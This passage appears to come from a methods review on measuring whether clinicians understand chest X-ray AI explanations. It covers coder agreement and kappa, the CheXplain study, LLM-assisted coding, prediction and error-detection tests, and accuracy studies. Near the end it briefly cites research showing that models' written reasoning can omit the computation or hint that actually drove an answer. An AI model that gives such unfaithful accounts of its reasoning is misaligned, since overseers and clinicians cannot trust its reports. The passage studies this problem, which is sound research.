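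Braun and Clarke reject the requirement to show agreement between coders in reflexive analysis. In their view, meaning depends on context and on who is interpreting it, so the researcher's perspective is a resource for the analysis. They argue that it is illogical to ask such a researcher to prove that her coding is free of bias. Other researchers want agreement but prefer that coders reach it by discussing difficult passages and rewriting the definitions. McDonald and colleagues note that finding out where people disagree can be more useful than showing that they agree. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* makes a narrower objection, that an agreement statistic risks giving an "illusion of rigor" if only the people who wrote the codebook can apply it consistently.

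Discussion is the usual practice in human-computer interaction, the field that CheXplain comes from. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 qualitative papers from two of the field's conferences, including the one that later published CheXplain. In 139 of them, the researchers described reaching some form of agreement, but only 32 papers reported measuring it.

Researchers who disagree about whether coders must reach the same result are often answering different questions. Asking why physicians think of the AI as a colleague means interpreting what they said, and a second researcher who interprets it differently is not necessarily wrong. To find out whether more physicians held true beliefs after using a tool, a researcher has to count them, and needs coders who would arrive at the same count separately.

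### Cohen's kappa on 40 claims

Suppose two coders each decide whether each of 40 claims describes the AI as comparing images. The most common statistic for measuring their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| A: no | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

They agree on 18 + 12 = 30 claims, so the observed agreement is 30/40 = 0.75. Coder A says yes to 60% of the claims and B to 55%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the claims and no to 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, which makes 0.51 in total. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

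κ = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a popular scale, 0.49 counts as "moderate", although McDonald and colleagues point out that the scale's creators described its divisions as "clearly arbitrary". For a related statistic, the customary minimum is 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The ten disagreements are more informative than the label because they can show where the codebook needs a rule. For example, if A said yes to "it knows what a normal chest looks like" and B said no, the codebook needs a rule for such remarks.

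*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree, if a code is much more common or rarer than its alternatives. Suppose coders A and B each check the same 40 claims for the idea that the AI read the patient's notes. Both find it in one claim, A alone finds it in two more, and B alone finds it in another. They agree on 37 of the 40 claims, or 92.5%, but kappa is 0.36. Dangerous misconceptions may well be rare, so a team should publish the whole table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa.

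Kappa is also easy to inflate. In simulations by Conry-Murray and colleagues, it rose when researchers tested agreement repeatedly or added an easy category, such as one for missing data. If A and B also code 40 greetings and remarks about the weather, and correctly say no to all of them, kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.70, which many researchers would accept, even though A and B still disagree about the same ten claims.

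To prevent this, coders should practise on some passages and take the test on others, usually 10% to 30% of the material, with a pass mark set in advance. They should report every attempt. They then have to settle any disagreements by discussion or by asking a third coder. In a discussion, a junior researcher may give in to whoever designed the tool. Conry-Murray and colleagues describe another option, a "gold-standard coder" who is an expert in the subject and whose codes take priority. They prefer expertise to agreement alone because two coders can agree perfectly while sharing a misunderstanding.

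### What CheXplain's participants said before and after

For CheXplain, one experimenter transcribed the sessions, coded the responses and developed the codebook along the way. A second experimenter reviewed the codes, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. Xie and colleagues report no agreement statistic, which was normal. However, someone who reviews another person's codes will tend to agree with them more often than someone who codes the transcript from scratch. The researchers also describe no attempt to hide whether each account came from before or after the tour of the tool.

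Before the tour, five of the six participants said they couldn't explain how the AI had reached its results. The sixth drew on what he already knew and said that "AI gathered a lot of images with readings similar to human radiologists". Afterwards, all six said that the AI had compared the X-ray with normal and abnormal images and with the patient's earlier images. Xie and colleagues write that these answers "captured the data-driven, learning-based nature of AI", and they report as one of the study's results that participants' accounts became more detailed and accurate.

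The accounts became more detailed, but whether they became more accurate depends on what the classifier does. Xie and colleagues describe it as taking a single chest X-ray, so it can't compare that X-ray with earlier ones. The paper describes two participants, a paediatrician and an internist, who mistakenly thought it did. The internist was the only one of the six participants whom the researchers rated an expert in radiology, so expertise didn't prevent the mistake. Xie and colleagues treat the confusion as a design problem and don't discuss what it means for their claim about accuracy.

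The paper is not entirely consistent about how common the mistake was. If all six participants said the AI had used earlier images, all six were wrong, but the researchers describe only two as confused. Perhaps the other four meant that seeing earlier images had helped them judge the result, and the summary merged the two ideas. The paper prints only short quotations, so readers can't check which they meant.

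The other half of the answer, about normal and abnormal images, is harder to score. The network learned from X-rays with and without each finding, which a physician might loosely call comparison. But it doesn't look up normal and abnormal X-rays when it processes a new one, although CheXplain's side-by-side images suggest that it does. A strict coder would mark the claim false, and a generous one might mark it half true.

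Three participants also said that the AI had shown where it was looking. But if the marked regions came from the dataset, as described in the paper, they didn't show what the network had used.

The accounts therefore seem to have become fuller and partly false. Xie and colleagues do not draw this inference, which rests on statements in different parts of their paper. The most accurate description of the AI that they quote may be the one from before the tour, which roughly matches how the network was trained.

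### Scoring claims against a list of facts

A team can avoid this problem by writing down the true facts about its classifier before the sessions and scoring each claim against them. For the man's X-ray, the list could have five entries, based on what a correct account contains:

1. The classifier used only today's image.
2. It learned from X-rays with labels taken from radiologists' reports.
3. The 80% is its estimate that the pneumonia label would be positive.
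4. The patch at the right base raised the score most, which the team has confirmed by covering parts of the image.
5. The classifier can mistake signs of a portable machine for signs of pneumonia.

The physician's first two claims match facts 2 and 4. Her other two are false because they contradict facts 1 and 3. Her precision, the share of her claims that are true, is 2/4, or 50%. Her coverage, the share of the listed facts that she stated correctly, is 2/5, or 40%.

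Precision and coverage are both necessary. A cautious physician who says only that the AI used today's image has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 20%. Another who talks for ten minutes may cover the whole list but add a dozen false claims. A physician who says "I don't know" before using the tool has a coverage of zero and no precision score, because she has made no claims. If she gives the account above after using it, she has gained two true beliefs and two false ones, and a team that reports only coverage will call this an improvement. The team should also report the number of false claims and list them, because some matter more than others. Believing that the AI checked last year's X-ray could harm a patient, while misremembering how many images the developers used would hardly matter.

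Some claims will be true but missing from the list, such as that the classifier looks for 14 entries. The team can add such a fact to the list but must then rescore everyone. Other claims will be too vague to score, such as "It uses data", which is true of any software and shouldn't earn credit. The codebook needs a rule for vague claims, or the coder will be tempted to interpret them generously in the accounts given after the explanation.

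Hiding which accounts came first reduces that temptation. Conry-Murray and colleagues call this masking. Someone who won't be coding can mix up the accounts from all the participants and remove phrases such as "as the tool just showed me". Some clues will remain, because an account that mentions a heatmap must have been given after the clinician saw it. The coders can at least score each claim separately, with enough surrounding text to understand it.

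Agreement between coders can't replace the list. If both coders for CheXplain had wrongly believed that the network compares each X-ray with stored ones, they would have agreed that participants who said so understood it, and kappa would have been high.

There is now some experimental evidence that coders share mistakes like this. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Overlap, the number of codes that two coders both chose divided by the number that either chose, averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. An education expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing their source preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance, although most researchers would take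 the models' lower overlap as a sign that they coded badly. For several codes, the expert rejected the interpretation that the people shared. The study used only one expert, so her biases may have affected the result. Claims about a classifier are easier to settle than a teacher's intentions, because the team can test them by running the classifier.

### What six participants can support

Even with perfect scoring, six participants provide limited evidence. Suppose five give a better account after the explanation and the sixth doesn't change. The simplest test, the sign test, ignores the sixth person and calculates how likely it is that all five changes would go the same way if improvement and decline were equally likely. The chance of five improvements would be (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, and the chance of five declines would be the same, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

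If five people change and all five improve, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.063, slightly above the conventional limit of 0.05. A study of six people can get below that limit only if all six change in the same direction, which gives 0.031. With five out of five, the true share of improvements among people who change could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 100%.

CheXplain's result shows the same pattern, with five participants improving and none declining, if the measure is whether a participant could give any account. But the sign test assumes that improvement and decline are equally likely when the tool has no effect. Someone who starts by saying "I don't know" can't get worse on this measure, so the test is biased in the tool's favor. Counting false claims has the opposite bias, because someone who starts by making no claims can't make fewer false ones.

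The test also can't show what caused any improvement, because CheXplain had no comparison group. Adding a small one might still leave the result inconclusive. If five of six physicians improved with explanations and only one of six improved without them, Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, would give a two-sided p-value of 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

In samples this small, the choice of a one-sided or two-sided test can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Baskerville and colleagues used one-sided sign tests for the PET-CT study, which test only for an effect in the expected direction. For the decision tree, eight radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt the system, one said less likely and one saw no difference. This result is significant with either test (p = 0.02 one-sided, 0.04 two-sided). Five changes out of five, all in the expected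 direction, would be significant only with the one-sided test (p = 0.03, compared with 0.06 two-sided).

### Thirty-six radiologists describe the same regions

Larger studies produce more text than two coders can comfortably read. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues collected 1,009 written descriptions from 36 radiologists at a conference and used software for much of the sorting. The study used CT scans of the lungs, not X-rays. A deep neural network had classified 20 cases as benign or malignant, five of them wrongly. To make the saliency maps, the team covered small blocks of each scan in turn and recorded how much the network's malignancy score changed.

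The radiologists saw one slice per patient with its map and the AI's decision. They drew boxes around the areas that mattered and described them in the words they would use in a report. Software grouped boxes that started close together. It also corrected spelling in the descriptions, removed common words and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. The researchers then merged words with the same meaning, such as "small" and "tiny", and counted how many descriptions of each area mentioned each topic.

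The grouping produced 41 areas, and the radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five (12%). This figure overstates their disagreement, because it appears to require nearly everyone to agree. On average, about 70% of the radiologists agreed about an area when the AI had classified the case correctly. Agreement was lower when the AI was wrong, at 66% for benign cases and 50% for malignant ones, but the AI made so few errors that these differences could be due to chance. A single slice also makes it hard to tell a nodule from a vessel, which a radiologist would normally do by scrolling through the scan.

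Still, the radiologists couldn't tell from a coloured area what the network had found there, and they interpreted it in different ways. Two physicians could both say "it looked at this spot" and receive the same code for location, even if one believes the AI found a tumour and the other believes a blood vessel misled it. A codebook for heatmap studies should therefore have one code for where clinicians think the AI looked and another for what they think it found there. Similarly, radiologists in the later PET-CT study could use heatmaps to check which lesions the AI had detected, but found the heatmaps too shallow to explain how it had chosen a cancer stage.

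Gandomkar and colleagues asked for descriptions of the image, not beliefs about the AI, so their study can't show whether anyone understood the network. Their method of counting words would also be risky for that purpose. It works reasonably well for terms like "nodule" and "spiculated", but it could treat opposite beliefs, such as "it used the old film" and "it never used the old film", as similar because they share nearly all their words.

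### Coding with a language model

Language models can handle such sentences, and researchers increasingly use them to code interviews. In the PET-CT study, Baskerville and colleagues gave their ten interviews to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A person defined the initial themes, and the team revised its instructions to the model several times. The researchers checked the findings against supporting quotations, and the human coder made the final decisions. Claude also drew the chart comparing the three types of explanation on each theme, and the team verified it.

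Checking quotations is a good defence against invented evidence, but it can't reveal passages the model overlooked, because those passages produce no quotations to check. The study doesn't report how often Claude and a person coding independently would have agreed. With only ten interviews, a researcher could have coded them all by hand to measure this.

The case for using a model is stronger when there is more to read. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), by Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, analysed 167 interviews about diabetes care, totalling more than 1.3 million words. Giving GPT-4o a whole interview and the definition of a code produced vague answers that missed relevant material. The team therefore broke each code into narrower questions, used software to find the passages most likely to answer them, and gave the model only those passages.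 A script checked that every quotation appeared in the interview. The researchers also added questions about problems and barriers to counter what they call positivity bias. This bias matters when people evaluate their own explanation tool, because a model that detects praise more readily than confusion will make the tool look better.

Language models may also split text differently from people. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), a language model found 40 or 41 mentions of consent procedures in 23 interviews, while the original researchers recorded 28 in their codebook, from 30 interviews. Neither count is necessarily wrong, but a difference that large would change a precision score even if everyone agreed about which beliefs were true.

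In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries argue that reflexive analysis needs a human who brings a personal standpoint to the material. They also object to using generative AI on grounds of social and environmental justice. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Binary Positions* that rejecting the technology entirely could stop methods from developing. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the objectors' core concerns but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use, and distinguishes AI-led analysis from work led by people.

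The methodological part of the objection is weak against scoring claims about a classifier, because it is usually easy to tell whether a physician said that the AI used last year's X-ray and whether it did. A model can reasonably do the first round of coding if neither it nor any other coder is told which accounts came before the explanation. Someone should code a sample of the transcripts without seeing the model's results, then count the claims the model missed and the ones it added. Any reasons the model gives for its codes are useful for finding mistakes, but they may not describe how it chose the codes.

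## Checking understanding with ratings, predictions and error detection

Coding clinicians' accounts takes two coders and a list of facts about the classifier. Tests with fixed answers are much quicker to score, so researchers can give them to more people. The table describes five such tests, using the example of the 70-year-old man whose X-ray the AI labelled "pneumonia, 80%".

| Test | What the physician does | How it can mislead |
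|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Rates "I understand why the AI gave this result" from 1 to 5 | She may feel that she understands when she doesn't |
| Mental-model questionnaire | Answers questions such as "Does the AI use earlier X-rays?" | She can guess, and the questions cover only what the researchers thought of |
| Prediction | Sees a new X-ray and says whether the AI will label it pneumonia | She can do well by diagnosing the patient |
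| Error detection | Sees a result and says whether it is wrong | She can do well by reading the X-ray and ignoring the explanation |
| Feature importance | Divides 100 points among the things that may have influenced the result | The correct answer depends on how the researchers measured influence |

### What healthcare studies usually ask

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* examined 82 user studies, all of which used a working model and explanations generated by software. Of these, 33 measured understanding, more than measured any other property. Of those 33, 17 relied entirely on participants' own reports, and only two used a questionnaire to test participants' mental models. This surprised the reviewers, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

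The questions also mix understanding of the explanation with understanding of the model. Users of CORONET, a tool for triaging patients, rated one statement about the explanation, "The scatterplot with all patients is easy to interpret", and one about the model, "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation in some cases". A clinician could find the scatterplot easy to interpret without knowing when or why CORONET may be wrong. In another reviewed study, most experts found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the main influences on a result, but the charts still didn't explain the model to them.

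Researchers could easily turn the second CORONET statement into a test by asking the clinician to describe a case the tool would get wrong.

Results are hard to compare across these studies because most teams wrote their own questions, and almost none reused questions from earlier work. About half of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants. Most teams also didn't record how much their participants knew about machine learning, although a novice and an expert may mean very different things by "I understand".

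### Heatmaps rated below no explanation

Wagner and Schlippe asked their 33 participants, about 15% of whom were medical students, to rate eight kinds of explanation, as well as no explanation at all. The table shows the average ratings out of 5 for the main formats.

| What participants saw | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 |
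| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 |

Participants rated heatmaps as less understandable than no explanation, and a box with a report as the most understandable. Wagner and Schlippe report no significance test for the difference in understandability between heatmaps and no explanation, so it may be due to chance. Participants also rated heatmaps significantly worse than no explanation for speed.

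The rating of 3.24 for the understandability of "no explanation" is hard to interpret. Participants probably meant that a plain X-ray is easy to read and that colours on top of it get in the way. This is useful for designers to know, but it is weak evidence of whether participants understood the AI. When asked whether they had all the information they needed to understand the diagnosis, participants rated heatmaps slightly higher than no explanation.

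There was also no single model for participants to understand. The researchers assembled some displays from separate sources, for instance by adding a report to an X-ray from a different dataset. They paired a box with a chatbot, although they knew of no published system that combined the two.

Each participant also saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format, and across all formats half of the participants trusted the incorrect ones. Even with the best-rated format, a box and a report, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The study gives no results for participants diagnosing the same X-rays without AI, so the AI may not have caused all of these mistakes.

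Some of the errors were detectable from the AI's output. In one of the paper's examples, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report meant to explain it describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A careful reader could have become suspicious without knowing how the model works.

Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, asked 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, to rate Grad-CAM and LIME explanations of two convolutional networks. One network detected pneumonia on children's chest X-rays and the other detected COVID-19 on CT scans. Nineteen clinicians preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. The team reports that 22 rated Grad-CAM's comprehensibility positively, but 13 of those gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, and only nine gave it a 4 or 5. One clinician gave LIME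 a low score because they were more familiar with the plain image.

One of the team's criteria was confidence, which it defined as how truthfully an explanation reflects the model's decision process. This is faithfulness, which nobody can judge by looking at a map. Sixteen of the 26 participants had never used an AI imaging tool. Nine said they were confident in the maps' accuracy and seven said they weren't, but these answers measure only how plausible the maps looked.

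### Eleven questions about a lung-nodule model

A questionnaire with correct answers can show when clinicians think they understand an AI system but don't. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, 20 radiologists and residents from seven Dutch medical centres answered 11 questions about a convolutional network that finds lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are malignant. They could answer "yes", "no" or "I do not know". They took the test before and after a tutorial on the AI, and again after reading seven scans with its help. Half of them saw explanations during the readings.

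The radiologists' average score rose from 5.7 to 8.6 after the tutorial, then stayed about the same with or without explanations. Someone who answered yes or no at random would average 5.5, so the radiologists started at roughly the level of guessing, although "I do not know" answers earned no points.

The radiologists therefore learned more from the tutorial than from using the AI. The tutorial had an advantage because it covered exactly what the questionnaire tested, which was what the model could do and where it commonly went wrong. But a hospital that wants its doctors to know these things could reasonably decide to teach them directly.

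The study is weaker evidence against explanations because its "explanations" couldn't have revealed how the network reached its malignancy estimates. They listed each nodule's diameter, solidity, margins and location, and two radiologists had written them by hand, although participants believed that they came from the AI. Trust fell significantly in the group that saw explanations. Some participants noticed that nodules with similar listed features got different estimates, so they had correctly learned that the list did not account for the AI's estimates. A fixed questionnaire measures that kind of learning only if it includes a question about it.

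Another drawback of the scoring is that a wrong answer and "I do not know" both earn zero, so a radiologist who went from being unsure to holding a false belief would keep the same score. As with coded accounts, researchers should report false beliefs separately.

### Predicting what the model will do

A clinician who understands a model should be able to predict some of what it does. Researchers call this simulatability. A prediction is harder to fake than a rating, but *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two ways participants can predict correctly without understanding the model.

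The explanation may give away the answer. A physician who reads "patchy opacity at the right base, consistent with infection" can predict that the AI's result was pneumonia, even if she knows nothing about the AI.

A radiologist can also predict the AI's answers by diagnosing the patient herself and assuming that the AI agrees. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 X-rays out of 100. A radiologist who reads all 100 correctly will predict 90 of its answers. If the researchers instead choose 50 X-rays that the classifier gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, the same strategy scores 50%. To do better, she has to know something about the classifier's mistakes.

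In a counterfactual version of the test, participants predict how the model would respond to an edited case. Researchers could cover the "portable" marker on the man's X-ray and ask the physician whether the AI would still report pneumonia. The edit doesn't change his lungs, so reading them again won't help her predict the AI's response.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, separated learning from testing to avoid giving away the answer. They tested 127 people recruited online, not clinicians. A simulated app classified people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, their gender, how much they had drunk, how long they had been drinking and whether they had a full stomach. Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people, seeing the correct answer and an explanation after each prediction. They then predicted its answers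 for 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

One group got counterfactual explanations, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five." Another got causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank five units." A control group was told only that John was over the limit. The table shows each group's accuracy over both phases and its total scores on satisfaction and trust questionnaires.

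| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's output significantly better than the control group, which got no explanations. It did not predict significantly better than the causal group, but it reported much more satisfaction and trust. The causal group gave the lowest ratings of all, although it predicted the output at least as well as the control group. A designer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that causal explanations were worse than no explanation.

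Participants were also not very good at the task, even though the app used only five features and guessing would have got about half the answers right. With practice they improved on gender and stomach fullness, which each have two possible values, but not on amounts such as weight. If the same holds for clinicians, they may find it easier to learn that portable X-rays mislead a classifier than to learn how its score varies with the density of a shadow.

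Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a simulated blood-sugar app. People who saw rule-based explanations reported a better understanding of the app than people who saw none. But they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

One reason for the difference is that an explanation can explain one case without giving the reader a rule for the next. Someone who knows that three units would have been fine for John still doesn't know whether they would be fine for Mary, who weighs less. A heatmap probably adds to the feeling of understanding, because a doctor who sees colour over the patch can assume the AI reasoned as she would.

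### Reasoning that sounds like a colleague's

Written reasoning leaves less for the reader to fill in, which could make the feeling of understanding even stronger. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains how this might happen. The paper is a conceptual argument that draws on other people's experiments and had no participants of its own.

Lack and colleagues argue that a model that writes "First, I identify the relevant variables" sounds like a person thinking. That alone doesn't make people defer to it, but many people also overestimate how objective and accurate computers are. Someone who sees the AI as a better thinker than herself may accept its reasons in place of her own. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which explanations contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I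 don't".

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models sometimes make mistakes in their written steps and still reach the correct answer, which suggests that they used some computation that the steps leave out. A clinician who has followed every step may then be confident about a process that didn't produce the answer.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons, but their evidence doesn't quite support going that far. Deference to the AI seems to depend on who reads the explanation. In skin-diagnosis experiments they describe, explanations, including some written by language models, made lay people more likely to go along with the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

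In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of AI visualisations for end users. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust also rose. They may have understood more, but the fluent text could also have raised their ratings without improving their understanding.

### Is prediction practical in radiology?

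Prediction tests arguably don't suit radiology. A CheXpert-style classifier calculates 14 probabilities from about 100,000 pixels. No radiologist could work these out in her head, and she doesn't need to, because the software shows them to her. A fair test also needs many cases, including plenty that the classifier gets wrong, and specialists have little time. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study each made 80 predictions about something much simpler than an X-ray.

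This is a good argument against asking clinicians to predict exact probabilities, but a much weaker one against yes-or-no questions such as "Will the AI flag this image?" A physician who knows that the classifier mistakes signs of a portable machine for pneumonia can predict that it may flag a bedside X-ray with clear lungs. Asking whether the AI is wrong about a particular image is even more practical, because physicians face that question with every result.

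Tests like these can be short. With 20 X-rays, half of which the classifier gets wrong, a physician would need 15 correct answers to do significantly better than guessing (two-sided p = 0.04). A team that only wants to assess physicians as a group can give each one fewer X-rays and pool their answers, as long as its analysis accounts for repeated answers from the same physician.

Rio-Torto and colleagues tested WeNLEX, which ties written explanations to a classifier, without recruiting clinicians. They used CheXagent, a vision-language model, in place of a human predictor, asking it whether a finding was present and counting how often its answer matched the classifier's. The answers matched 82.5% of the time with the X-ray alone, 88.8% with the X-ray and the explanation, and 90.5% with the explanation alone.

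CheXagent did slightly better without the X-ray, so it probably got most of its answers from the text. Explanations of this kind can name the diagnosis outright, which gives away the answer, as it would to a human participant. The results still show that the text contains information about the classifier's output, and a developer can use a check like this to discard explanations that contain none.

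Testing explanations on CheXagent can't show how a clinician would interpret them, or whether she would read them. Rio-Torto and colleagues also trained a version of WeNLEX to write for people without medical training. CheXagent was worse at identifying the diagnosis from these simpler explanations, although patients would presumably have found them easier. CheXagent also can't form the false belief that the AI compared the X-ray with last year's, which is the kind of mistake that a study of clinicians needs to find.

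### Spotting the model's errors

In an error-detection test, researchers show clinicians some correct results and some wrong ones and ask which are which. The researchers have to count both the wrong results that clinicians accept and the correct ones they reject, because a clinician who rejects everything will catch every error.

Suppose a clinician sees ten correct results and ten wrong ones. Without explanations, she rejects five of the wrong results and two of the correct ones. With explanations, she rejects eight of the wrong results and five of the correct ones. She catches three more errors but also rejects three more correct results, so she has become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct results from wrong ones.

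*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) used a graded version of this test. Two radiologists, with two and 12 years of experience, saw 240 positive predictions from a DenseNet-121 across six findings. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each prediction once with three kinds of heatmap and once with a counterfactual, a short looping video in which the features behind the prediction gradually disappeared. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. Ideally, they would have given every correct prediction a 5 and every false one a 1.

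With the videos, their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher than with heatmaps (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false predictions was also higher, by 0.04 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.57). The gap in confidence between correct and false predictions therefore grew by only 0.11 points. The researchers report no test of that increase, and finding that one change is significant and the other isn't doesn't establish that the two changes differ. They also say that false positives remained hard to detect.

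The videos worked better for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. When the classifier mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass, as it sometimes did, the video showed the port shrinking, so the radiologist could see what had caused the error. For pneumothorax, one radiologist came to believe the network was relying on the chest tube. Researchers could check this specific claim by removing the tube from the image, and they learn more about the model from it than from a confidence score.

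Confidence ratings still mix a radiologist's understanding of the classifier with her own reading of the X-ray. She can give a prediction a 1 because she has worked out that the classifier relied on the port, or because she looked at the lungs and saw no mass. The study had no round without explanations, so its results can't distinguish these reasons. It also included no cases in which the AI missed a finding, and an explanation that helps a doctor reject false alarms may not help her catch a disease the AI missed.

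### Giving points to the right features

Researchers can also ask clinicians how much each part of the image affected the AI's output, and compare the answers with measurements from the model. Suppose the 80% for the man with the cough came mainly from the "portable" marker. The physician divides 100 points among three parts of the man's X-ray to rate their influence. The team then covers each part in turn and runs the classifier again to measure how much the output changes.

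| Part of the X-ray | Her points | AI's probability with it covered | Fall from 80% | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at the right base | 80 | 70% | 10 points | 25% |
| Outline of the heart | 15 | 78% | 2 points | 5% |
| "Portable" marker | 5 | 52% | 28 points | 70% |

To match the model, she would have to move 65 of her 100 points to the marker. A good explanation should reduce that number. The score measures how far her allocation is from the model's behaviour, so she can't improve it by being right about the patient.

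The measured shares depend on the team's method. Covering one part at a time misses effects that depend on two parts together, and adding a fourth part to the list would change the shares. The physician may also misread the question and award points for what matters in diagnosing pneumonia rather than what affects the model's output. The two could differ greatly for real models, since the image-only classifier in Lotfinia and colleagues' audit depended so little on the regions that radiologists had marked.

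Researchers have begun to make similar comparisons for the written reasoning of language models. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants read reasoning laid out in several ways and picked the step that mattered most. Clearer structure helped them notice where the reasoning changed direction, but their agreement on the key step was only between 0.11 and 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one step really was decisive, many participants must have picked the wrong one.

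Sometimes no step in a model's written reasoning is decisive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important steps seem with how much each one changes the model's expected result. It counts a step as consequential if it shifts that result by at least 0.1 and the shift lasts. Without hints, the model usually wrote at least one consequential step. When the researchers added a hint to the question, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B", most of the model's responses had no consequential step, not even one that mentioned the hint.

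The words "suspected pneumonia" in a referral note could act as a hint of this kind for a vision-language model. If they did, a physician who gave most of her points to the patch would score badly.

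## What explanations do to the accuracy of clinicians' X-ray readings

Hospitals buy diagnostic AI to help doctors get more diagnoses right, so many researchers judge explanations by accuracy and don't ask what doctors believe about the model. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, most of which involved medical images or video. Of the 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

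Doctors' accuracy matters more to patients than their understanding of the model does. But accuracy measures that understanding only indirectly, because a doctor can become more accurate just by copying a good model's answers.

### How copying the AI raises accuracy

Suppose a physician working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 X-rays correctly, and an AI diagnoses 90 correctly. If she accepts every answer the AI gives, she gains 20 points without learning anything about it. A second physician knows the AI's typical errors well enough to correct five of the ten, so she gets 95 right. Their overall scores differ by only five points, but on the ten X-rays the AI gets wrong, the first physician scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Accuracy on those X-rays is a much better indicator of how well a physician understands the AI than overall accuracy, although a physician can also catch an error just by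 reading the X-ray well.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed 222 physicians chest X-rays with diagnoses that experts had verified. Only some of the X-rays had an annotation marking the finding. Annotations raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042). The gain among radiologists was 3.4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12). The two gains are too close to establish that annotations help non-radiologists more. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment also can't show whether annotations help physicians recognize wrong advice.

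The annotations may have helped physicians see the disease, or they may have made the advice more persuasive. Either would have raised accuracy, because the advice was always correct.

A second part of the experiment suggests that persuasion played some role. Gaube and colleagues labelled the same kind of advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Accuracy with the AI label was 4.2 points higher among non-radiologists and 3.2 points higher among radiologists. Neither difference was significant on its own, but the label's effect was significant when all the physicians were analysed together. The label contains no information about the patient's lungs, so the effect, if real, must come from physicians accepting the advice more readily.

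When clinicians read scans more accurately with AI, the improvement can come from the AI's answer as well as from its explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. Almost all of the gain came from the prediction, and the additional gain from the heatmap was not significant.

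### Boxes and prototype images, with right and wrong advice

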